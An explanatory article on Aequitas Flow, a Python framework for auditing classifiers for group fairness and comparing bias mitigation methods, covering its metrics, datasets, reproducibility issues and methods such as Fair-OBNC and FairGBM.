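# Aequitas Flow: running and judging fair machine learning experiments

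## What Aequitas Flow adds to the 2018 audit toolkit

Aequitas Flow is an open-source Python framework for training classifiers with bias mitigation methods and comparing the results on fairness and accuracy. These classifiers make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether an application for a bank account is fraudulent or whether a patient will stop coming to a clinic. A classifier can be accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about one group of people than about another. A bias audit measures these differences without changing the model. A bias mitigation method is meant to reduce them by changing the training data, the training process or the model's scores.

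Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues described the framework in *Aequitas Flow* (2024), a seven-page paper. They submitted it to the Journal of Machine Learning Research in May 2024, and the journal published it that October. Version 1.0.0 of the Aequitas package, which contains Flow, had already come out on January 30, 2024, according to Safety CLI's *Aequitas*, an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities. Sérgio Jesus, the first author, worked at both the University of Porto and Feedzai, a Portuguese company that sells fraud-detection software. Four of his seven coauthors also listed Feedzai as their affiliation.

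Pedro Saleiro and Rayid Ghani are the only people who co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 paper that introduced the original Aequitas. Saleiro worked on the first toolkit as a postdoc with Ghani at the University of Chicago, then moved to Feedzai to lead a research group on fairness and ethics, according to PyCon DE's conference biography, *Pedro Saleiro*. By the month the journal paper appeared, The Portugal News (2024) already described Saleiro as formerly of Feedzai. Saleiro is now co-founder and Chief AI Officer of Opnova, a startup that automates repetitive IT work, according to ECO News' *Opnova IA wins Black Hat global startup contest* (2026).

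### How the 2018 audit works

Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) designed *Aequitas* for data scientists who build models and policymakers who decide whether to accept them. They released the toolkit in May 2018 as a Python library, a command-line tool and a web application, which let officials upload a file and get a report without writing code.

The file is a table with one row per person and columns for the label (the true outcome, 1 or 0), the model's score, and at least one sensitive attribute such as age, sex or race. The audit doesn't require the model or the data that went into it, so an outsider can audit a system whose workings are secret, as long as the developer hands over the predictions and the outcomes are known. If the scores are risk estimates between 0 and 1, someone has to turn them into decisions. Public programs often select the k people with the highest scores, because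 they have money or staff for only k people.

Comparing the model's decisions with the labels puts each person into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The toolkit counts the cells separately for each group and derives rates from the counts. Four of these are error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) divides a group's false positives by the number of people in the group whose label is negative, while the false discovery rate (FDR) divides them by the number whom the model marked positive. The false negative rate (FNR) divides the group's false negatives by the number of people in the group whose label is positive, and the false omission rate (FOR) divides them by the number whom the model marked negative. Two other metrics use only the model's selections, not the labels.

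A disparity is a group's value on one of these metrics divided by the value for a reference group. The user picks the reference. It could be the largest group, the group with the lowest value, or one that history has favored. A group passes the parity test on that metric if

τ ≤ disparity ≤ 1/τ

where τ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With τ = 0.8, the disparity has to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. Saleiro and colleagues call this setting the "80% rule", a name familiar from American employment guidelines, where it applies to the rates at which employers select applicants. Aequitas extends the same band to error rates, which is a convention and has no special legal or statistical standing. It's also a test of ratios, so error rates of 0.1% and 0.2% fail it while 40% and 49% pass.

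Suppose a model makes predictions about 1,600 people. Group A, the reference group, has 1,000 members, 100 of whom are labeled positive. The model correctly flags 60 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 negatives. Group B has 600 members, 60 of whom are labeled positive. The model correctly flags 36 of them and wrongly flags 54 of the 540 negatives.

| Metric | Calculation within a group | Group A | Group B | Disparity | Passes at τ = 0.8? |
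|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all members | 10.5% | 15.0% | 1.43 | No |
| Share of the flagged | flagged ÷ flagged in all groups | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0.86 | Yes |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ negatives by label | 5.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 | No |
| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ positives by label | 40.0% | 40.0% | 1.0 | Yes |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ flagged | 42.9% | 60.0% | 1.4 | No |
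| False omission rate | false negatives ÷ not flagged | 4.5% | 4.7% | 1.05 | Yes |

One set of predictions passes three tests and fails three. The model finds the same share of real cases in both groups, so cases in group B are no more likely to be missed. But people who are not cases are flagged twice as often in B as in A. The pass on the share of the flagged means little here because it results from B's small size. B makes up 37.5% of the people and 46.2% of the flags.

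### Choosing a metric with the Fairness Tree

Before the release, Saleiro and colleagues asked data scientists and policymakers to try the toolkit on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on which one suited their problem. In response, the team worked with policymakers to design the Fairness Tree, a branching diagram that leads from a policy choice to a metric.

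The main fork is whether the intervention helps or hurts the people the model selects. If it helps them, as housing assistance does, the people who lose out are those who needed it and didn't get it, so the user should compare false negatives, through the FNR or the FOR. If it hurts them, as an inspection that ends in fines does, the people to worry about are those the model selected wrongly, so the user should compare the FPR or the FDR. In the example above, the same model is therefore fair to group B if a flag brings an offer of help and unfair if it brings a fine.

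Somebody has to make this choice because a model usually can't satisfy every metric at once. Saleiro and colleagues cite proofs of one such conflict by Jon Kleinberg and others and by Alexandra Chouldechova. If a risk score is calibrated (a given score means the same probability in every group) and the positive outcome is more common in some groups than in others, the groups can't have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates unless prediction is perfect.

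The distinction between help and harm is less clear in practice than on the diagram. One of the toolkit's test cases was a system for identifying police officers at risk of an adverse incident, so that the department could offer them training or counseling. The team decided that both kinds of error mattered and checked both the FDR and the FOR.

### What the first audits found

The most detailed case came from a large American city that wanted to help people who cycle repeatedly through its jails and courts. Its preventive program had room for 150 people. Saleiro and colleagues built several hundred models to pick them from about 400,000 candidates, training each on past records and testing it on a later period. Of the 150 people the best model chose, 73% returned to the criminal justice system within six months. The figure was 43% for the city's existing heuristic, which ranked people by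 how often they'd had recent contact with the system, and 4.4% for random selection.

Because the program was meant to help people, the team looked at false negatives. The false negative rate (FNR) was not useful because the list had only 150 people. If 4.4% of 400,000 people reoffend, the list misses around 99% of those roughly 17,600 people in any group. The team therefore used the false omission rate (FOR), which was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for whites, a disparity of 1.6. Adults aged 18 to 25 had twice the FOR of those aged 36 to 55. The comparison between men and women passed the test.

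These disparities are weaker evidence about the model than they appear. The FOR is the share of future reoffenders among the people the model did not select, and the model selected only 0.055% of African Americans and 0.028% of whites. Removing so few people from a group changes its FOR by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The figures of 5.6% and 3.5% are therefore almost exactly the two groups' underlying reoffending rates, and any other list of 150 people would have given nearly the same disparity. Saleiro and colleagues reported that the city's heuristic was more biased than their model on both the FOR and the FDR, but they did not give the numbers. The difference in FOR disparity must have been tiny. The difference in FDR disparity could have been larger, but that comparison is based on very few people, since only about 15 of the 150 on the model's list were white.

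A second case allows a more reliable comparison because the selected share was much larger. An HIV clinic could offer extra support to 10% of its patients and wanted to know who was likely to drop out of care. The team compared its model with a set of rules that imitated a clinician's judgment. White patients had a higher FOR than African American patients under both, but the ratio fell from 1.39 with the rules (10.7% against 7.7%) to 1.19 with the model (8.6% against 7.2%), which is inside the 80% band. The model missed fewer men and fewer women than the rules did, but the ratio between men's and women's FOR stayed at 1.56.

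Saleiro and colleagues concluded that many of the models did have biases, but that in most cases the practices they would replace were "much more biased". Their cases support a narrower claim. The models were clearly more accurate than the earlier methods, and in the clinic one racial disparity shrank. For the police system, the team compared accuracy with the old method but reported no audit of the old method. Comparing a model with the practice it would replace is still the right approach, because a biased model may be an improvement on a worse rule of thumb. An agency that audits only the model can't tell whether it is.

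### From an audit to an experiment

An audit ends with a list of disparities, and the user then has to decide what to do about them. In the two-group example, a flag might lead to a fine. To bring the FPR disparity down to 1.25, the model could then make at most 33 false positives in group B, 21 fewer than it does now. A stricter cut-off for B would remove some false positives, but it would also miss some of the 36 people the model rightly flagged. If it missed more than six of them, the FNR disparity would also leave the band. Whether any cut-off can remove 21 false positives without losing more than six true positives depends on how the scores are distributed. Retraining the model on different data, or with a fairness constraint, might work better. The only way to know is to try the options and audit each of them.

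With the 2018 toolkit, users had to find or write the mitigation methods themselves, train a model with each, tune the settings, and feed every set of predictions back into the audit. Flow automates these steps. The user supplies a dataset and chooses the methods, and the framework trains many models, audits each one, and plots them by fairness and performance. In the README for DSSG's *aequitas*, the developers say the purpose of the release is to add bias mitigation to bias audits. At publication, the framework came with 15 methods and 11 datasets.

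Aequitas Flow therefore uses the 2018 audit to measure models. Users can now compare hundreds of candidate models on a metric they picked with the Fairness Tree, where before they could only use it to pass or fail the models they had. The choice of metric now matters more, since a poor choice also affects model selection.

The intended audience has also changed. Jesus and colleagues write for researchers who want to test a new mitigation method against existing ones, and for practitioners who want to deploy the method that best suits their goals. They argue that poor tools have kept empirical comparisons few and narrow, which has held back the use of mitigation methods in high-stakes settings. Policymakers, one of the two intended audiences in 2018, can still use the audit, but running an experiment requires some Python.

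### The comparison with AIF360 and Fairlearn

Two widely used packages offered mitigation methods before Flow did. IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in 2018, and Fairlearn began at Microsoft. Jesus and colleagues complain that neither package has a pipeline for running experiments, so users need other software to split a dataset or search for good hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. They also complain that the packages' classes are inconsistent. In the May 2024 preprint, they explain that classes that seem to do similar jobs can take different inputs, return different outputs or use different names for the same operation. For example, AIF360's DisparateImpactRemover leaves most of its parent class's functions unimplemented. Someone who wants to compare five methods may therefore have to write five versions of the surrounding code, and each version could introduce a difference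 unrelated to fairness.

The paper sets out the comparison in a table:

| Feature | AIF360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas before Flow | Aequitas Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group fairness metrics | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-processing methods | Yes | Partial | No | Yes |
| In-processing methods | Partial | Yes | No | Yes |
| Post-processing methods | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Standardized interfaces for extension | Partial | Partial | No | Yes |
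| Hyperparameter optimization pipeline | No | No | No | Yes |
| Binary classification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model selection | No | No | Partial | Yes |
| Comparison of methods | No | No | No | Yes |
| Plotting | No | Partial | Yes | Yes |

Flow's developers drew up this comparison table and chose its rows, and they give no criteria for what counts as partial. For instance, AIF360 gets only "partial" for in-processing methods, while Flow gets full marks with two entries in the README, one of which runs models from Fairlearn. The rows on hyperparameter search and on comparing methods are more informative, because they describe what Flow's developers set out to build and what users of the other packages would have to add themselves.

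Flow doesn't support regression, which AIF360 and Fairlearn both do. This is the only row of the comparison where Flow falls behind, and it matters to anyone whose model predicts a quantity, such as a salary or the size of a loan. Flow's metrics would be hard to extend to regression because they all start from counts of right and wrong yes-or-no decisions.

The table is also more than two years old, and piwheels' release list, *fairlearn*, shows four new versions of Fairlearn between October 2024 and June 2026. According to the *v0.12.0* notes, CorrelationRemover, a pre-processing method, became fully compatible with scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. This partly addresses the complaint about inconsistent classes. Fairlearn's *v0.13.0* added another pre-processing method, PrototypeRepresentationLearner, and let users of its threshold-adjusting tool relax most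 fairness constraints instead of enforcing them exactly. The changes in *v0.14.0* are mostly maintenance. The table's "partial" for Fairlearn's pre-processing now seems a little harsh, but the lack of an experiment pipeline is still a fair criticism.

In May 2026, the current release of AIF360 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was still version 0.6.1, which dates from April 8, 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360*.

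Much the same is true of Aequitas. Jesus and colleagues promised ongoing updates with more methods, yet the package page, DSSG's *Aequitas*, still offered version 1.0.0 in May 2026. In August 2025, ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, found no code changes or activity on reported issues in the previous 90 days, though developers pushed to the repository in January 2026. Of the three packages a new project might use, Fairlearn is the best maintained, and Flow is the only one with a ready-made way to run and compare experiments.

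## Setting up an experiment that others can repeat

Suppose a bank wants to find out which mitigation method best evens out its fraud detector's false positive rates across age groups, and wants an outside researcher to be able to check the answer. In Aequitas Flow, the bank starts the comparison with a configuration and ends with saved models and predictions. Whether the researcher gets the same numbers depends on the configuration and on several things it doesn't include.

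### From configuration to saved output

The user describes the run in a configuration file or a Python dictionary, which specifies the datasets, the methods and the hyperparameter search method. An `Experiment` object reads this description, builds the other components and runs them. Starting the run takes two lines of Python, one to load the configuration and one to call `run()`.

The Dataset component loads the table and divides its rows into training, validation and test sets. Models learn from the training rows, the user compares model settings on the validation rows, and the test rows are reserved for a final check. Within each set, Flow keeps the features, labels and sensitive attribute as separate objects called X, y and s.

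The Optimizer then runs a series of trials for each method. In each trial, it uses Optuna, an open-source search library, to choose hyperparameters from the ranges in the configuration, and trains a model with them. It then calls the audit code to measure the model's fairness and performance, and stores the results. The configuration sets the number of trials. Jesus and colleagues advise users to create an Optimizer only through an Experiment, so that its inputs are consistent.

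Users can also load a dataset or train a single method without an Experiment. This is convenient for exploring, but the user's own script is then the only record of the run. DefaultExperiment, a simplified version of Experiment, needs only a dataset and fills in the methods and search settings.

### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Six of the eleven built-in datasets form the Bank Account Fraud suite, which Jesus, Pombal and colleagues presented in *Turning the Tables* (2022). Each dataset has a million rows and 30 features. Each row represents one online application to open an account at a large consumer bank, and the label is 1 if the application was fraudulent. The sensitive attributes are age, income and employment status. The bank rejects applications that a model flags, so a false positive denies an honest person an account. This makes the false positive rate the natural fairness metric.

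To create artificial applicants, the team added random noise to the bank's records, grouped ages and incomes into bands, and trained a generative adversarial network (a model that learns to produce data resembling its training data) on the result. They used it to generate 2.5 million applications and kept a million whose monthly volumes and fraud rates roughly matched those in the original data. The bank's records are private, so outsiders can't regenerate the data, but they can repeat an experiment by downloading the same files.

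Fraud makes up between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications, depending on the month. A model that flags nobody is therefore about 99% accurate, and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on this data, and the example plot in the Flow paper uses the true positive rate instead.

The Base dataset imitates the bank's data, and the other five have deliberate biases. Variant I makes the groups more unequal in size, Variant II widens the difference in their fraud rates, and Variant III makes fraud easier to detect in one group. In Variant IV, the groups' fraud rates differ only during the training months, and in Variant V, fraud is easier to detect in one group only during those months.

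The applications run from February to September. Jesus and colleagues train on the first six months and test on the last two, as is common in fraud detection. A deployed model scores applications that arrive after its training data, and fraud becomes more common in the later months. A random split would put some of September's applications into the training set and hide that change. It would also remove the difference in bias between training and test data that Variants IV and V are meant to have.

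Flow also needs validation rows, so one sensible split is August for validation and September for testing. Each month has between 95,000 and 150,000 applications, at most about 2,250 of them fraudulent. The test would therefore measure false positive rates quite precisely but true positive rates less precisely, especially for a small age group.

### The Folktables datasets

The other five datasets come from Folktables, a Python package that Ding, Hardt and colleagues introduced in *Retiring Adult* (2021). It turns responses to the American Community Survey, a large, mandatory US census survey, into prediction tasks. Ding and colleagues wanted to replace UCI Adult, a dataset drawn from a 1994 survey and used in more than 300 fairness papers. The task in UCI Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and in 1994 about 88% of Black Americans and 89% of women earned less. A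 simple model could therefore do well on these groups by predicting a low income for almost everyone. Logistic regression was 92.7% accurate for women and 85% accurate overall.

The table lists the Folktables tasks for the whole United States in 2018. The last two columns compare gradient-boosted decision trees, a strong standard method for tabular data, with a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

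| Task | What the model predicts | People included | Rows | Accuracy of one answer for all | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, working at least an hour a week, income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
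| ACSEmployment | Employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | Employed, over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

All five tasks include age, race and sex, but some tasks are more useful than others for comparing mitigation methods. On ACSMobility, boosted trees are only about two percentage points more accurate than a model that gives everyone the same answer. A method could remove all disparity by reducing the trees to such a model, and it would lose very little accuracy.

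Researchers still use these tasks, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates models on all five. But a task's name alone doesn't identify the data. Folktables offers each task for the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, 255 versions in all. Ding and colleagues found that the effect of mitigation methods varied greatly from state to state, so anyone reporting a result on "ACSIncome" also has to give the year and the area.

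Even that may not be enough, because *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) also uses ACSEmployment data from 2018 but gives its size as 2.3 million rows, about 900,000 fewer than in the table. Perhaps only one count excludes people outside the age range. A reader can't tell from the name, so it's worth publishing the row count or, better, the file itself.

### Using other data

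For a quick start, the user passes DefaultExperiment a table in pandas, the usual Python library for tabular data, and names the label column and the sensitive attribute. A full Experiment can read a CSV or parquet file and lets the user split the rows at random or by the values in a column.

A random split is reasonable when the rows are independent and the population is stable. A split column is better if the data has dates, as in the fraud example, or if the same person appears more than once. Giving all of a person's rows the same value in that column ensures that the model isn't tested on people it has already seen. Saving the column also lets someone else reproduce the split exactly without a random number generator.

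Users may have to work around some problems. According to the README, sensitive attributes must be in pandas' categorical format. In March 2024 a user reported that the code's type check wrongly required a different format, according to *Issues*, the list of reported problems kept by Data Science for Social Good (DSSG), which hosts the code. That report and another about inconsistent names for the label column were still open in about October 2024, according to ecosyste.ms' *dssg/aequitas issues and pull requests*.

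### Choosing the search and its size

The configuration also sets the search algorithm, the number of trials, the number of parallel jobs and the random seed. Grid search tries every combination of the listed values, which soon requires a lot of computation. Four hyperparameters with five values each make 625 combinations. Random search draws combinations from the ranges and stops after the chosen number of trials, so the user can limit the computation in advance.

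DefaultExperiment offers four sizes. The totals below assume the ten methods listed in the README:

| Size | Models per method | Models per dataset | Models for all eleven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | 1 | 10 | 110 |
| small | 10 | 100 | 1,100 |
| medium | 50 | 500 | 5,500 |
| large | 100 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

The test size is useful only for checking that the code runs. At the medium size, the bank in the example would train 500 models on its own data. The largest total is on the scale of serious research on the subject, since *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* also reports training 11,000 models, over six datasets.

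The same number of trials can search one method's settings less thoroughly than another's. Fifty trials cover the possible settings well for a method with one or two hyperparameters, but much less well for one with eight. If a method with many hyperparameters loses by a small margin, the user should give it more trials before rejecting it.

A seed makes random choices repeatable by starting the random number generator from the same point each time, but it may not be enough when several jobs run in parallel. Some search algorithms use the results of finished trials to choose the next settings, and parallel trials can finish in a different order on another machine. Running one job at a time is safer for an exact repeat, although training 500 models will then take longer.

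### What a second person can check

Flow makes experiments easier to repeat than a collection of one-off scripts does. The configuration file records the methods, the search ranges and the seed in one place, and Jesus and colleagues designed the components to interact deterministically. Flow can also save the transformed data, the fitted models and the predictions.

The saved predictions may be the most useful part. If the outside researcher also has the labels and the sensitive attribute, they can audit the bank's models again without training anything, for instance by comparing false negative rates instead of false positive rates, or by moving the threshold for flagging an application. The bank should turn on the option to save predictions before the run and keep the files, even if privacy law prevents it from publishing them.

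The configuration can't record what happened to the data before Flow loaded it. The documentation for UCI Adult, for example, gives only the 1994 census database as the source, so to reconstruct the dataset, Ding and colleagues had to identify the survey and match 15 columns against more than 400 candidate variables. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows instead of the original 48,842. They think the counts differ because they couldn't exactly match one poorly documented variable that the dataset's creators had used to select people.

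The reconstruction also let them move the $50,000 threshold. Mitigation methods lost much more accuracy when equalizing the groups' selection rates with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A researcher who repeated an experiment without knowing the threshold could run every method correctly and still reach a different conclusion. Flow's users should therefore publish their data preparation script along with the configuration.

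### When the instructions don't match the code

Repeating an experiment requires installing the package and calling it correctly, but the documentation is inconsistent about how to do so. In May 2026, the quick-start example on Saleiro and colleagues' PyPI page still created an experiment with `DefaultExperiment(dataset, label="label", s="sensitive_attribute")`. Their README had already replaced this by May 2024 with `DefaultExperiment.from_pandas`, which takes the arguments `target_feature` and `sensitive_feature`. The PyPI page also lists nine methods, while the README lists ten.

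The examples for `predict_proba`, the function that produces a model's scores, conflict in a similar way. The journal paper passes the features and the sensitive attribute, while the README passes the features, the true labels and the sensitive attribute. Python matches these arguments by position, so the second is the sensitive attribute in the paper and the labels in the README. The paper's version makes more sense, because a bank doesn't know the true label of a new application when it needs a score. Users can check which arguments the function takes in their installed version.

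Installation can fail too. On March 1, 2024, a month after the release, a user reported that the package would not install on Python 3.12. The report was still open in about October 2024, according to ecosyste.ms. In a Posit forum thread, *Python package requires GLIBC version 2.29 but RHEL 8 cannot support it*, another user couldn't run Aequitas on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 because the prebuilt file for FairGBM, one of the mitigation methods, required a newer system library than Red Hat 8 has. Compiling FairGBM from source solved the problem once the user and a colleague got a separate build tool working.

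### The same version number for different files

Reporting the version of every package, the usual way to avoid such surprises, is not enough for Aequitas. In May 2026, PyPI had four ready-built files for version 1.0.0. Three are about 3.1 MB and the other is 930 kB, so they can't all have the same contents. Someone uploaded two of them using Python 3.12.5, which came out in August 2024, more than six months after Aequitas 1.0.0. By default, pip, Python's standard installer, picks the file with the highest build number. A researcher who installed Aequitas in February 2024 and one who installs it now would both report version 1.0.0 but could be running different code.

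Some of the differences could affect results. In the weeks after the release, developers proposed fixes to how Flow loads data, to the names of the Bank Account Fraud datasets and to a method that removes features. To identify the exact code they used, users can record the SHA-256 hash (a fingerprint of a file's contents) that PyPI publishes for each file, or install from a specific repository commit and record its ID.

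The requirements file sets only a minimum version for several other libraries, including pandas and SciPy, according to ecosyste.ms, so a new installation may get later releases than the original experiment used. Saving a complete list of installed versions with the results solves most of this problem. A Docker container would solve more, because it packages the software with its system libraries. But the repository's Dockerfile still used Python 3.6.6, from 2018, when ecosyste.ms recorded a scan in August 2025, so users would probably have to write a new one.

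### Upkeep

The code in the repository has changed since version 1.0.0. A March 2026 copy of DSSG's GitHub page shows that the repository was last updated on February 3, 2026, and had 43 open issues and 12 open pull requests (proposed code changes).

The lack of automated tests is a particular concern for repeatability, because tests can catch changes that accidentally alter results. On the day of the release, developers opened an issue about adding tests, and it was still open around October 2024. By then they had proposed tests for the datasets and drafted some for the methods.

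The package has users, and ecosyste.ms counted 23,831 downloads from PyPI in one month, around September 2025. That count includes automated installations and downloads by people who only want the bias audit, so it is a poor measure of how many people run experiments with Flow. A team that plans to rely on Flow for several years should keep its own copy of the code and the datasets.

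## Choosing among the bias-mitigation methods

The bank in the example still has to decide which methods to put in its configuration. The choice depends mostly on which parts of its system it can change, and on whether it may use a customer's age when it decides on an application. In the README, Saleiro and colleagues list ten methods:

| Method | Stage | What it changes | Does each new decision require the person's group? |
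|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence Sampling | Pre-processing | Which training rows the model sees, and how often | No |
| Massaging | Pre-processing | Training labels near the decision boundary | No |
| Label Flipping | Pre-processing | Training labels that look wrong | No |
| Data Repairer | Pre-processing | Feature values | Yes, if new data gets the same repair |
| Correlation Suppression | Pre-processing | The set of features | No |
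| Feature Importance Suppression | Pre-processing | The set of features | No |
| FairGBM | In-processing | The training objective of boosted trees | No |
| Fairlearn Classifier | In-processing | The costs of errors, over repeated training runs | No |
| Group Threshold | Post-processing | The cut-off for each group | Yes |
| Balanced Group Threshold | Post-processing | The cut-off for each group, under an overall limit | Yes |

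A "no" applies only if the sensitive attribute isn't also one of the model's ordinary features. Flow's examples also pass the attribute to FairGBM's `predict_proba`, although the method doesn't need it after training.

Jesus and colleagues count 15 methods but don't list them. Their count includes "base estimators", ordinary classifiers with no fairness step, which the README leaves out. The README also combines methods in two of its entries. Fairlearn Classifier covers two algorithms, and Prevalence Sampling covers both oversampling and undersampling, which the paper's example plot shows separately. Splitting these entries brings the README's total to twelve. The remaining three could be base estimators, but that is a guess.

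It's also unclear whether DefaultExperiment runs the threshold methods. Its `methods` setting accepts "all", "preprocessing" or "inprocessing", but the README lists no post-processing option and doesn't define "all". If "all" leaves out the two threshold methods, a medium-sized run trains 400 models instead of 500. To make sure they are included, users can name them in a full Experiment and check that they appear in the results.

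### Resampling and relabeling the training data

Prevalence is the share of a group's rows with a positive label. If 2% of older applicants in the training data are labeled as fraudsters and only 1% of younger ones, a model can learn to treat age, or anything correlated with it, as a sign of fraud. Prevalence sampling evens out the two rates by dropping rows (undersampling) or repeating them (oversampling). Dropping fraud cases is a significant loss for the bank because it has few of them. Repeating rows keeps all the data, but the model may memorize the repeated cases.

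Massaging keeps every row but changes some labels. It trains a single model to rank the rows, then flips labels close to the decision boundary. The flips go from positive to negative in the group with the higher prevalence and from negative to positive in the other. If the original labels were correct, massaging makes the training data less accurate.

Label flipping is more selective because it looks for labels that are probably wrong. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) adapted it from Ordering-Based Noise Correction (OBNC), an older method that ignores fairness. The adaptation is intended for data in which past discrimination has corrupted the labels. For instance, a bank that rejects an application never learns whether it was fraudulent, and may record it as fraud.

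Fair-OBNC trains an ensemble of classifiers on the suspect data and lets them vote on every row. The margin of a row is

M = (2v_y − v) / v

where v is the number of votes and v_y the number that agree with the recorded label. If two of ten classifiers agree with the label, the margin is −0.6. The method sorts the rows whose label the majority rejects, with the most lopsided votes first, and works down the list. OBNC would flip a fixed number of these labels. Fair-OBNC flips a label only if doing so brings the groups' prevalences closer together.

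Suppose 10% of 10,000 training rows are positive and the user accepts a deviation of a tenth, so each group's prevalence should lie between 9% and 11%. A group of 4,000 with a prevalence of 13% has 80 positives too many, and a group of 6,000 with a prevalence of 8% has 60 too few. The method flips up to 80 suspicious positives in the first group and up to 60 suspicious negatives in the second. It stops early if it reaches the user's maximum share of flips or if the remaining votes are too close. The printed formula for these counts has the wrong sign for groups above the range, but the text and the pseudocode give the right direction.

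Prevalence sampling, massaging and Fair-OBNC all equalize the share of positive labels across groups, which does not necessarily equalize a model's error rates. In the two-group example, 10% of each group has a positive label. If the training data had the same shares, these methods would have nothing to correct, even though the model wrongly flags people in group B twice as often as people in group A.

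### What the Fair-OBNC experiment found

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested the method on Variant II of the Bank Account Fraud suite, grouping applicants into those aged 50 and over and those younger. They first shuffled the age column to remove any link between age and the rest of the data. They then corrupted the older group's labels at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, flipping only negatives, only positives, or both. For each method they drew 50 sets of hyperparameters, trained LightGBM models (fast gradient-boosted trees) and tested them on clean labels, flagging the top 1% of scores.

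The table shows how many training labels were correct after each treatment when the team corrupted only negative labels. The column for untreated labels is calculated from the noise rate and the roughly equal group sizes.

| Noise rate in the older group | Labels left alone | OBNC | Massaging | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 97.5% | 75.2% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| 10% | about 95% | 77.3% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
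| 20% | about 90% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 92.4% |

Fair-OBNC was the best of the three correction methods, but it was only slightly better than doing nothing. At the 20% rate, it cut the share of honest older applicants labeled as fraudsters from 20% to 11.3%, but it also falsely labeled 3.8% of honest younger applicants as fraudsters. Massaging mislabeled 10% of them. Both methods even out prevalence between the groups partly by adding errors to the younger group, whose labels were clean.

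OBNC did far worse because it flipped about 27% of all labels on average, including over 90% of the real fraud cases. The earlier *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) had found that OBNC was the best method for recovering original labels. That result evidently doesn't carry over to data where only one row in a hundred is positive and the user has to guess how many labels to flip.

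The trained models matter more than the labels. On average across the noise levels, Fair-OBNC improved demographic parity (here, the lower group's flag rate divided by the higher group's) by 150% over training on the noisy labels, but the models caught slightly less fraud. Prevalence sampling did about as well and is much simpler. Massaging reduced demographic parity to zero because the models gave their highest scores to the people it had relabeled as fraudsters, all from one group. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran no significance tests.

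The data repairer and the suppression methods made no visible difference. They remove traces of the sensitive attribute from the other features, but shuffling the age column had already removed those traces, so the experiment was unlikely to show an effect.

The team used Aequitas's implementations of all the methods, including Fair-OBNC, which the package calls LabelFlipping. They published the code for running the experiment in a separate repository. The study therefore shows Flow's methods in real use, but it is weaker evidence that Flow's experiment pipeline is useful.

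### Changing the features

The data repairer gives each feature the same distribution in every group. For example, an applicant whose income is at the 30th percentile for their age group would be assigned the income at the 30th percentile of all applicants. People keep their rank within their group, but income alone no longer indicates age. Combinations of features still might, since the method repairs each feature separately. The bank has to know an applicant's group to repair a new application. If it repairs only the training data, the model will receive unrepaired values that it wasn't trained on.

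Suppression removes features altogether. Correlation Suppression drops every feature whose correlation with the sensitive attribute exceeds a limit. Feature Importance Suppression trains a classifier to predict the attribute, removes the feature that helps most, and repeats this until the remaining features predict the attribute poorly. This repeated search can find features that reveal the group only in combination, but it takes longer and may remove more features. Either method can remove useful information about fraud, because a feature that reveals age may also be one of the best signs of fraud.

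### How FairGBM trains under a constraint

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) added fairness constraints to this process. All six authors listed Feedzai as an affiliation.

To equalize false positive rates, FairGBM sets one constraint per group, c, which is the highest group's rate minus this group's rate. In the two-group example, the value is 5 percentage points for group A and zero for group B. The user can allow a small gap. Each constraint has a multiplier λ, a weight of zero or more, and training looks for a balance in

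L(f) + λ₁c₁(f) + … + λₘcₘ(f)

where L is the usual prediction loss of model f and m is the number of groups. The model's scores should make this sum small, while the multipliers should make it large. As long as a gap remains, its multiplier keeps growing and the gap becomes more costly for the model.

Boosting needs a gradient, meaning how much the sum would change if a person's score moved slightly. A false positive rate doesn't provide one. If the model raises an honest applicant's estimated fraud risk from 12% to 27%, the number of false positives doesn't change. It rises by one only when the risk crosses 50%. FairGBM therefore replaces the count with a smooth proxy, log(1 + e^s), where s is the applicant's score in log-odds. For this applicant, the proxy rises from 0.13 to 0.31. Its slope equals the estimated risk, so training pushes hardest to lower the scores of honest people the model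 rates as high risk. A similar proxy for people with positive labels handles false negative rates.

Training starts with the same score for everyone and with all multipliers at zero. Each round then has these steps:

1. Calculate the gradient for every training row, using the proxy in place of the real rates.
2. Fit a small tree to the negative gradients and add a fraction of its output to the scores.
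3. Measure the real gaps between the groups' rates, multiply them by a learning rate, and add the results to the multipliers.

The last step can use the real rates because updating a multiplier requires only the size of the gap. Using them keeps training directed at the actual constraint, even though the trees are fitted to an approximation of it.

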